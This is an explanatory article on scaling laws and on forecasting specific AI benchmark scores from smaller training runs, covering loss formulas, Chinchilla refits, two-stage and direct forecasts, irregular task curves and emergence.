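# Testing scaling-law predictions on specific AI capabilities and resolving the forecasts

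## What scaling laws predict and what people forecast from them

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates an AI model's prediction error to the model's size and the amounts of data and computation used to train it. Laboratories use scaling laws to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat. Other people use them more loosely to forecast whether AI will manage a particular task within a few years, such as passing an exam or drawing a scene exactly as described, and some bet on the answer. These forecasts also require assumptions that no scaling law contains.

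### Loss, parameters, data and compute

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss is the average of these scores over every token in a text. A probability of one half on the right token gives a score of 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.61, and certainty gives 0, so lower is better. Some researchers prefer to report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

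The loss depends on three quantities that the developer controls. *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. *D* is the size of the training data, measured in tokens. *C* is the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in the whole training run. For ordinary language models, a rule of thumb is that *C* ≈ 6*ND*, or about six operations per parameter per token, so a developer with a fixed compute budget who wants a bigger model has to train it on less text.

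### One scaling law, written out

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in model size, in data and in compute, with some of the trends running over more than seven orders of magnitude. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put size and data into one formula:

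$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The size term, *A*/*N*^α, is the extra loss from having only *N* parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. The data term, *B*/*D*^β, is the extra loss from training on only *D* tokens. Researchers estimate the five constants by training many small models and fitting the curve to their losses. Hoffmann and colleagues used more than 400 runs.

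Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later reconstructed 240 of those runs from a published figure and refitted the formula. They estimated the floor *E* at 1.8172. For the size term they got *A* = 482.01 and α = 0.3478, and for the data term *B* = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

With these constants, multiplying the number of parameters by ten cuts the size term to about 45% of its original value and leaves the other two terms unchanged. The floor of 1.8172 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6.

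The formula is useful for choosing between two ways to use the same compute budget. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model with 40 to 70 billion parameters would have been a better use of the compute, and they trained one, Chinchilla, to check. The table applies the refitted formula to both models (figures rounded) and includes their average scores on MMLU, a set of exam-like multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

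| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Size term | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss, with the floor | 2.000 | 1.974 |
| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Chinchilla loses a little by being small and gains more by having read more, and it did beat Gopher on almost everything that Hoffmann and colleagues measured. This is the attraction of scaling laws: the largest models in the fit had about 16 billion parameters, and the advice held for one more than four times that size. (Hoffmann and colleagues point out that they had only two comparable runs at large scale, so the check is a thin one.)

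The constants are less reliable than the shape of the curve. The values that Hoffmann and colleagues first published imply training on roughly 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla was trained on 20. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the mismatch to an optimiser that stopped too early, made worse by rounding. Their own fit gives about 20. They also calculated that error bars as narrow as the published ones would have required about 600,000 training runs. The shape is also an approximation. The formula puts model size (*N*) and data (*D*) in separate terms, but *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found that their effects do not fully separate.

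A scaling law also depends on how the models were trained. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 a model 5.5 times larger trained on 1.8 times the data, while Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended increasing both equally, by a factor of about 3.2. Part of the disagreement came from the learning-rate schedule, which controls how fast a model changes over the course of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, which made short runs perform worse than they could have.

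The formula gives loss for a stated model size and amount of data but doesn't include a date, so anyone forecasting the loss in a particular year has to guess what developers will spend and how much their methods will improve. That guess can be badly wrong. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found from loss figures OpenAI published in November 2026 that the company's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A straight line through the earlier years would not have predicted this acceleration.

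### Why a loss does not give a task score

Suppose that one in every 100,000 tokens of a model's test text is a digit in the answer to a sum, and that the probability the model gives the correct digit rises from 1% to 100%. Its average loss falls by less than 0.00005. That drop is too small to see on a loss curve, but the model goes from failing an arithmetic test to getting a perfect score.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) describes how well different sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, added three-digit numbers. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. Overall loss improved smoothly across the same range. Ganguli and colleagues compare overall loss to climate and performance on a specific task to weather, because a seasonal average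 varies far less than the temperature on a given day and is easier to predict.

A lower loss doesn't guarantee better performance on a given task. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, tied on two and did worse on four (college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic). A forecaster using the loss formula could not have picked out those four in advance.

The gap has widened since, because developers no longer stop at next-token prediction. They now call that stage pretraining and follow it with reinforcement learning, in which they reward the model for good answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the Kaplan of the 2020 paper and now at Anthropic, notes that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning. By Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o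 and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A model with a lower loss can even have a lower capability score. Kaplan gives GPT-4.5 a loss of 0.876 and a score of 137, and o3 a loss of 0.902 and a score of 149.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much improvement pretraining loss misses in open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores still rose about half as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this result holds for the leading closed models. If it does, even approximately, a forecaster who knew every future pretraining loss exactly would still lack much of the information needed to predict task scores.

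### Three claims that people run together

People arguing about scaling tend to conflate three claims: that loss falls predictably with scale, that a model's score on a given task can be predicted from loss or compute, and that scale will give models most of the abilities they still lack. They often treat evidence for one claim as evidence for the others.

The claim about loss is well supported, within the limits already described, but it is modest. The exponents are small, so a developer has to multiply compute many times over for a small drop in loss, and can't tell from that drop what new things the model will be able to do.

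The claim about task scores is harder to assess because it is true of some tasks and false of others. Ganguli and colleagues found that lower loss tends to go with better performance *on average* over many tasks, which is much less useful for forecasting a single task. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, an early attempt to forecast scores from scale, extended the trends in benchmark results from eight models of different sizes to larger ones, but warned that such projections can't be derived directly from the scaling laws for loss. Human judgement was not a very good substitute. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted on average that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023, but Chinchilla had already scored 67.6% by March 2022.

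People still make forecasts of this sort from loss alone. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that progress in prediction is the key to understanding advances in AI. On OpenAI's private test code (a different scale from the one in the table), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70. The past pattern is striking, but the forecast names no task, so it is hard to see what result would count against it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who responded to the published curve by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The essayist Gwern had raised the same problem in *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020,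 asking "How do we predict what emerges when?"

Gwern asked this as a believer in the third claim, usually called the scaling hypothesis, which is also the essay's title. It holds that intelligence comes from simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a large enough scale, so making current kinds of model larger will bring most of the missing abilities. A scaling law is an equation, so researchers can measure its error with a new training run, but the scaling hypothesis has no equation to check. Loss could keep falling exactly as the law predicts while some ability never arrived, which would be evidence against the hypothesis but not against the law.

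The scaling hypothesis has weaker and stronger versions. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended a version of it in 2022 and attached probabilities. He gave 90% to the claim that the first system most people accept as artificial general intelligence will descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3. He gave 66% to the claim that it will also do without the hand-built symbolic components some critics recommend, and only 40% to the strongest version, in which it needs no further paradigm change. The more skeptical *larger language models may disappoint you* argues that scale mostly makes a small model's existing strengths more reliable and does not add fundamentally new ones.

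### The red sphere and the blue cube

Compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, has drawn more argument than most missing abilities. In 2022 Alexander asked DALL-E 2, then OpenAI's image generator, for "a red sphere on a blue cube", with a yellow pyramid to the right and a green table underneath. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that most of the ingredients appeared, including cubes, spheres, and the colours red and yellow. The sphere was also on top of the cube more often than chance would explain. But DALL-E 2 could not keep track of which colour belonged to which shape or where each shape should go. A model that has only learned which things tend to appear together has little reason to prefer a red sphere on a blue cube to a blue sphere on a red cube, because both pictures have the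 same parts.

Critics thought such failures showed a limit of the whole approach. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus stressed how hard compositionality was for current language and image models, and a commenter called Vitor told Alexander that the failure lay at "the very heart of the issue", because these systems had no internal model of the world. Alexander expected ordinary progress to fix it within a few months. He and Vitor could not settle the disagreement with a loss curve, so they agreed on a handful of prompts, a deadline and a rule for what would count as a correct picture.

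Testing a forecast like this involves much the same steps each time, in roughly this order. The forecaster predicts a task score from smaller training runs, checks whether the task follows a predictable curve, and projects several years ahead, usually from published scores because the laboratories keep their small runs private. If the forecast concerns compositional generalisation, someone has to find a test of it, in language or in images, that a model cannot pass by recalling familiar combinations. The two sides then write terms and later judge the outputs against them. They need a result before they can discuss the question that started the dispute, which is what a failure or a success implies about scaling.

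## Predicting a task score from smaller training runs

To forecast how well a planned model will do on a task, a developer can train a series of much smaller models, score each one and extend the trend to the planned size. This approach gives the forecaster more control than any other, because every model in the series can have the same data and training method. Outsiders who have access only to published scores cannot use it.

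A two-stage forecast uses training compute to predict the model's loss on the correct answers, then uses that loss to predict accuracy. A direct forecast fits accuracy to compute without using loss. Researchers disagree about which works better, but the preparation is much the same for both.

### Choosing the metric and training the series

The choice of metric can determine whether small models give any signal. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) scored multiple-choice questions without showing the model the options. They calculated the model's loss on the text of each possible answer and counted the answer with the lowest loss as its choice. These scores track progress even in small models. In the more familiar format, where the model sees all the options and replies with a letter, models stay at chance until they have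 several billion parameters. Bhagia and colleagues did forecast lettered MMLU scores to within half a point, but they needed the large models' own scores from the first quarter or half of training, which takes much more compute.

The prompt also affects the score. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, found that Llama 2 models did better when the prompt included worked examples, and that most of the gain came from the first few. So every model in the series has to get the same prompt, which should be the one used for the final score. Their results are also a reason not to apply a fit to another family of models. The formula they fitted to small Llama 2 models was off by about 3 points or less for the larger Llama 2 70B, but it underestimated the score of Google's Gemma-2-2B by 26 points on common-sense questions.

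Even within one model family, changing the mix of training data can shift the curve of score against compute. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, trained two series of models with the same architecture and data sources but different proportions of web text, code, mathematics and other data. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of an everyday scene) and on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Each curve therefore holds for one data mix. Developers generally want to improve the mix before the big run, and doing so partly invalidates the forecast.

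### Correcting for chance and holding runs back

Guessing on a four-option test gives about 25%, so a score of 40% is less impressive than it looks. The usual correction rescales accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1:

$$Q' = \frac{Q - Q_{\text{random}}}{1 - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

Here *Q* is the raw accuracy and *Q*_random is the accuracy from guessing. A raw accuracy of 0.40 becomes 0.20, and 0.55 becomes 0.40. After extrapolating, the forecaster reverses the formula to convert the result back to raw accuracy.

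Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, measured the floor for each multiple-choice benchmark instead of assuming it. They trained ten tiny models, each with less than 10¹⁷ FLOPs, and averaged their scores. They also excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance from the fit, because scores that low vary too much to show a trend.

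The forecaster then sets aside the largest runs, fits a curve to the rest and measures how far the curve misses the runs it has not used. A curve can closely match the points it was fitted to and still be wrong just beyond them. A small miss is reassuring mainly about extrapolations of a similar size to the one tested. If the held-out runs used six times more compute than the others, the result is much better evidence about runs with another six times more compute than about runs with a thousand times more.

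### From compute to loss to accuracy

The reason to predict loss first, and then predict the task score from it, is that loss can improve while accuracy stays the same. If a model's probability for the right answer rises from 5% to 20% but a wrong answer is still more likely, its loss on the right answer falls a lot but its score does not change.

Bhagia and colleagues trained a "ladder" of 16 small models. They used four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and trained each size for four lengths, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. They then used the ladder to forecast the task scores of two much larger models of the same design, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. The ladder took less than 1% of the compute of the two larger models combined.

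For the first stage they borrowed the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to general loss, with its size term, data term and floor, and fitted it separately to the loss on each task's correct answers. For the second stage they fitted an S-shaped curve from that loss, *L*, to accuracy:

$$\text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b$$

For MMLU, Bhagia and colleagues got *a* = −0.74, *b* = 1.00, *k* = 4.83 and *L*₀ = 0.62, with loss measured in bits per byte of answer text. At very high loss the curve levels off at 26%, almost exactly what guessing would give. As loss falls, the curve rises towards 100%, most steeply around a loss of 0.62. The second stage has plenty of data because checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) fall on the same curve as finished models. They used about 1,400 checkpoints.

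The forecasts for MMLU were off by 0.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.3 for the 13-billion one. They were within about 2 points on HellaSwag and two other common-sense tests, PIQA and Social IQa. The average miss over all eight tasks was about 4 points, mostly because of two sets of school science questions. The forecasts were 10.4 and 11.1 points too low on ARC Challenge, the harder set, and 8 and 10 points too low on ARC Easy.

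Errors can add up over the two stages, as they did in the ARC Challenge forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model. The loss forecast was off by 7.0%, and the accuracy curve was off by 7.6% even when Bhagia and colleagues gave it the true loss. Chained together, the two stages were off by 16.9%. An error in the loss matters more where the accuracy curve is steeper. By the fitted constants, an error of 0.01 in the loss changes the predicted score by up to 2.3 points on HellaSwag but by at most half a point on CommonsenseQA, another common-sense test. Errors can also cancel. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the two stages were off by 11.4% and 4.3% separately but, by luck, only 1.8% together.

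Meta used the two-stage method to extrapolate much further. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a forecast of Llama 3 405B's score on ARC Challenge, the same test on which the ladder's predictions were inaccurate. The forecast was based on runs of at most 10²² FLOPs and was only slightly too low, although the 405B model was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 3,800 times as much compute.

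Meta had an advantage in the second stage because its researchers added the older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small runs and so helped determine the upper part of the curve. The choice of test may also have helped. Strong models are nearly perfect on it (GPT-4 had already scored 96.3%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023)), and the curve is flat there, so an error in the predicted loss barely changes the predicted score. Meta showed the result for this one benchmark, so it is hard to know how typical it was.

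### Straight from compute to accuracy

OpenAI had made a well-known direct forecast earlier, while it was training GPT-4. The task was HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python. OpenAI registered its predictions before training ended, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It fitted this power law, in which *C* is training compute and α and *k* are constants:

$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

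A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed, and the left side averages the logarithm of this rate over a set of problems *P*. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the other forecasts were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

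This forecast deserves credit for being made in advance, but it covered only problems that every small model could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. That excluded the problems that only a bigger model could solve. It also predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is an unusual quantity to forecast. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its average pass rate is 50%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to 30%. The average pass rate, which is what people usually quote and bet on, can't be calculated from an accurate forecast of the average logarithm alone.

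Krajewski and colleagues, a team at Apple, fitted a power law to the logarithm of the overall score instead:

$$-\log(Q) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

*Q* is accuracy, corrected for chance where necessary, and the formula's only two constants, *A* and α, are specific to the benchmark. As compute grows, the right side shrinks towards 0 and accuracy rises towards 1, following an S-shaped curve when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Krajewski and colleagues leave out a floor term like the *E* in the loss formula because they assume that a perfect score is possible. They also give a version with a maximum accuracy below 1, because some benchmarks contain wrong or ambiguous answers.

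They tested the formula on 12 benchmarks with 130 training experiments, using models with up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. For the main test they kept the ratio of tokens to parameters at 20, fitted the formula to runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on the science questions of SciQ to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. A more flexible formula with six constants had an average error of 2.5 points. Each formula was more accurate on six of the 12 benchmarks, so the simple one's advantage is small, though it also has fewer constants to estimate.

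Krajewski and colleagues also gave model size and data separate terms in the formula, so that it covers other ratios of tokens to parameters, and extended it to tests that allow several attempts. Their code benchmarks can count a problem as solved if any one of *k* attempts passes, and their forecasts of these scores missed by 2.8 points on average in cases not used to fit the formula. Forecasting a test with a best-of-*n* rule requires a curve of this kind, because a curve for single attempts would underestimate the score.

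Like the ladder, the formula depends on the training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4, a collection of general web text, the formula still fitted eight tasks well, but the models scored at chance on code and mathematics. The formula describes models straight after pretraining, and Krajewski and colleagues warn that later training can change the scores.

### Which route to trust

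In Krajewski and colleagues' comparison on their own runs, direct forecasts with the two-constant formula missed by 1.5 points on average. Two-stage forecasts missed by 4.4 points when the second stage was a straight line and 4.7 when it was an S-curve. They attribute the larger misses to the second stage magnifying small errors in the loss predicted by the first. Bhagia and colleagues had seen an extreme case of this magnification with a different loss that also takes the wrong answers into account. On PIQA, accuracy rose from chance to 83% as that loss fell from 0.69 to 0.65.

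Yet Bhagia and colleagues also tried predicting accuracy directly from model size and data, and found it less reliable than using two stages. Their direct formula had seven free constants and only 16 finished models to fit them to. On CommonsenseQA the fitted curve ignored model size altogether, which shows that there was too little data for so many constants. This counts against that formula more than against direct forecasting. Krajewski and colleagues' two-stage forecasts, in turn, predicted loss from compute alone, whereas the ladder treats model size and data separately, so neither study quite tests the other's method.

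The direct formula looks like the better default for a forecaster who has a dozen or more runs, a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, and scores well above chance. Two stages make more sense when loss has started to fall but accuracy has barely changed.

Interpreting the accuracy figures also requires knowing how far the researchers extrapolated, measured here from the largest small run to the model they were forecasting.

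| Forecast | Route | Jump in compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on HumanEval (OpenAI) | Direct | At least 1,000 times | Very accurate for one group of problems, too high for the easiest |
| Llama 3 405B on ARC Challenge (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | Two-stage | About 3,800 times | Slightly too low |
| 13-billion model on eight tasks (Bhagia and colleagues) | Two-stage | About 200 times | Average miss 4.2 points, worst 11.1 |
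| Larger runs on 12 benchmarks (Krajewski and colleagues) | Direct | Up to 6.7 times | Average miss 2.0 points, worst 5.6 |

The most thorough test covers by far the shortest extrapolation. The long extrapolations went well, but each involved a single benchmark that the developer chose to publish. Bhagia and colleagues also tried a longer extrapolation, to a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 6 trillion tokens, using a ladder of smaller models whose total compute was 0.45% of the target's. Their errors grew overall but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa.

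### A worked forecast

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs scores 0.40 on a task where guessing scores zero, and one trained with 10²¹ FLOPs scores 0.55. In the direct formula, −log *Q* (natural log) is 0.916 for the smaller model and 0.598 for the larger. The tenfold increase in compute multiplied −log *Q* by 0.652, so α is about 0.185. The formula applies the same factor for each further tenfold increase. At 10²² FLOPs, −log *Q* is 0.598 × 0.652 = 0.390, so the forecast accuracy is *e*^−0.390, or about 0.68. At 10²³ FLOPs, the forecast is about 0.78.

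| Training compute (FLOPs) | Accuracy | If the second score were 0.58 | If guessing scored 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ (measured) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10²¹ (measured) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 10²² (forecast) | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 10²³ (forecast) | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The third column shows how fragile the forecasts are, since raising one measured score by 3 points raises both of them by nearly 5. A 3-point difference can easily be noise on a small test. On OpenBookQA, a science test with 500 questions, the standard error of a score near 0.55 is about 2.2 points. On MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, it is about 0.4. The last column uses the original scores but assumes a four-option test, with the chance correction applied before the fit and reversed afterwards. Without the correction, the forecasts would have been 2 or 3 points too low.

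Two runs are also too few to show whether the formula suits the task. A curve with two constants can pass exactly through any two such points, so the fit would look perfect even if the formula were wrong. A third run, at 10²² FLOPs, would test the formula. If that run scored 0.60 instead of the predicted 0.68, the forecaster would know that something was wrong before anyone paid for a run ten times larger.

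A bet usually needs a probability as well as a best guess, and Krajewski and colleagues do not give calibrated ranges for their forecasts. The errors on held-out runs are a reasonable starting point for estimating that probability. If the forecaster thinks that errors at 10²³ FLOPs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, a forecast of 0.78 implies only about a 70% chance that the model scores at least 0.75.

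### When accuracy is too noisy at small scale

All of this assumes that small models' scores already show a trend. Krajewski and colleagues found that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from task to task. Below it the scores are mostly noise. (Some tasks follow no simple curve at any scale, which is a separate problem.)

Bhagia and colleagues suggest a warning sign that a forecast may be wrong, which is how much the loss on a task varies over the last ten checkpoints of the largest small model. Measuring this takes little compute. Across ten tasks, the variation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in the second stage of their forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model. Most of that correlation comes from WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, which had both the noisiest loss and the largest error. Without it, the correlation across the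 other nine tasks is only about 0.33. The check is worth making, but a steady loss is weak evidence that a forecast will be right.

A newer approach measures something other than accuracy. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) run a model over a solution written by an expert, either a person or a stronger AI model. At each token they record how well the model's predictions agree with the expert's text, for example whether the expert's next token was among the model's top five predictions. They then take a weighted average over the solution's tokens. Ten measures of agreement and eight ways of weighting the tokens give 80 possible proxies, all from one pass through the text. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict the right next step when given the earlier ones, so these proxies can change while accuracy is still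 at chance.

The proxies need especially little compute when used to compare training data. Patel and colleagues used models of 4 to 90 million parameters to rank 25 sets of training text by how well a billion-parameter model would do after training on each. The best proxy put more than 85% of pairs in the right order with about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. Ranking the sets by the small models' test scores needed roughly 10,000 times more compute to match that accuracy. Developers can use such a ranking to choose training data, which is easier than predicting the resulting model's score.

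Patel and colleagues predicted scores themselves by following a single 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B, through its training. They fitted curves to its first 80,000 steps and used them to predict accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times further on. The typical error was 2.4 points using the proxies, 5.9 using general loss and 5.5 using compute. Errors varied a lot between tests, and the proxy was the best of the three on only five of the ten. On HellaSwag, the proxy prediction was off by 0.3 points and the loss prediction by 9.4, but on OpenBookQA the proxy prediction was off by 6.9 points and the compute prediction was almost exactly right.

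This was also mainly a test of the link between proxy and accuracy. Someone making a forecast early in training would also have to predict the proxy's later value. Patel and colleagues tested that step separately, over about four times the compute, and found that the proxy followed a smooth curve. No single proxy was best everywhere, so a forecaster has to choose one from early results and may choose badly. It is also unclear whether curves from one model's training carry over to models of different sizes, as a forecast from small runs would require. Patel and colleagues have not yet shown that proxies can forecast accuracy on hard reasoning tests, where small models' own scores are least informative.

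## Checking whether the task follows a predictable curve

Every forecast from small runs assumes that the task score follows a curve that continues past the largest of those runs. For many tasks, this is false. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed scores that Samir Gadre and colleagues had published for 46 tasks. Only 18 tasks (39%) improved smoothly as the models' loss fell.

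They counted a task as smooth if its scores lay close to this curve:

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

Here *x* is the loss on validation text (text the model did not train on), *y* is the task score, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted constants. The other 28 tasks were sorted into five groups.

| Behaviour | What happens to the score as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction along the way |
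| Noisy | It improves, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no clear direction |
| Breakthrough | It stays low and then climbs steeply, in an S shape |

The 39% figure makes forecasting look slightly less reliable than it is, because an S-curve fits breakthrough tasks better than the formula above does. Bhagia and colleagues' ladder uses an S-curve, so it could handle some of these tasks if the small runs cover part of the curve's rise.

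### The same task can show different trends

Lourie and colleagues also found that the trend can depend on which text researchers use to measure loss. Researchers need a common validation text to compare models trained on different data, and no choice is obviously right. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 (general web text) and on RedPajama (a broader collection) fell on the same curve when the validation text came from C4. When the validation text was code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed to do much better at the same loss. This is probably because C4, unlike RedPajama, has very little code, so C4 models have a high loss on code however good they are at everyday scenes. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, changing the validation text reversed which training data looked better.

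The way of running the test matters too. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that Gadre's team and another team, led by Ian Magnusson, had both used. On CommonsenseQA, one team's scores changed direction as loss fell, while the other's followed a clean curve. The two teams had used different numbers of answer options, different prompts and different model designs, and they did not always present the answers in the same format, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible. On BoolQ, Magnusson's models showed no trend only because their losses covered too narrow a range. (There was also a plain mistake. The software that Gadre's team used had a wrong answer key for Social IQa, and Lourie and colleagues had to leave that test out.)

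Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) give clearer evidence about answer format in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and trained it further on a mix of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times with different random seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, some runs scored close to 0 and the rest scored 25% or more. A score near 0 is far below guessing, which means the model was not replying with one of the listed options. A sudden rise on a test like this may therefore show that models have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions, with little change in what they know about the subject.

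### Why a lower loss can give a lower score

Multiple-choice tests have another source of irregularity, even with the prompt and the data fixed. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced it by following the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score:

1. The model assigns a probability to the text of the right answer, out of everything it could have written next.
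2. The scorer divides that probability by the total for all the listed options, which gives the right answer's share.
3. The option with the largest share counts as the model's choice. The question scores 1 if that option is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The probability in step 1 is only for the right answer, but the later steps also depend on the probabilities of the wrong ones. Suppose the right answer out of four has a probability of 0.4. The model gets the question right if the other three have 0.2 each, but gets it wrong if one of them has all of the remaining 0.6. Forecasting the right answer's probability is therefore not enough to predict whether the model gets the question right.

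For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the result of each step tracked training compute in five model families. On ARC Challenge, the correlation between compute and the log probability of the right answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. The correlation for the right answer's share was above 0.75 for only about 40% of questions, and for accuracy the percentage was even lower. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

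The table gives invented probabilities for one question and three models of increasing size.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Tempting wrong answer | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Other two wrong answers, together | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Loss on the right answer | 2.30 | 1.61 | 0.92 |
| Right answer's share of the four | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Result | Right | Wrong | Right |

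The right answer's probability doubles at each step, so the loss on it falls steadily. The medium model still gets the question wrong because the tempting answer's probability has risen even more. This could happen if models learn a popular misconception before the correction. If half the questions on a test behaved like this one and every model got the other half right, accuracy would fall from 100% to 50% and then return to 100%.

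Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such swings need not cancel out over a long test, because probability moving from one wrong answer to another changes the score only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer. They suggest also forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers, separately for each question. They are unsure that this can work, since these probabilities can vary by several orders of magnitude for the same probability of the right answer.

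This mechanism explains how a trend can break, but we can't use it to predict how often that will happen. In practice, the swings often seem to matter less than the mechanism suggests. Krajewski and colleagues found that the log probability of the right answer accounted for more than 95% of the variation in a benchmark's overall accuracy.

### Are sudden jumps real?

The best-known irregular pattern is emergence, in which a score stays near chance and then rises sharply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected dozens of examples. One was Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance, even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the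 changes they had proposed. It had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much compute as the largest of the earlier models. A forecast that extrapolated the earlier flat scores would have wrongly predicted that PaLM would do no better than chance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued in 2023 that the sharpness usually comes from the scoring. Suppose that an answer is *L* tokens long, that it counts only if every token is right, and that each token is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then:

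$$\text{Accuracy} \approx p^{L}$$

For an answer of five tokens, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises accuracy from 3% to 17% to 59%, so steady progress on single tokens looks like a sudden jump on whole answers. A short test exaggerates the effect, since a model whose true accuracy is 0.1% will probably score zero on 100 questions.

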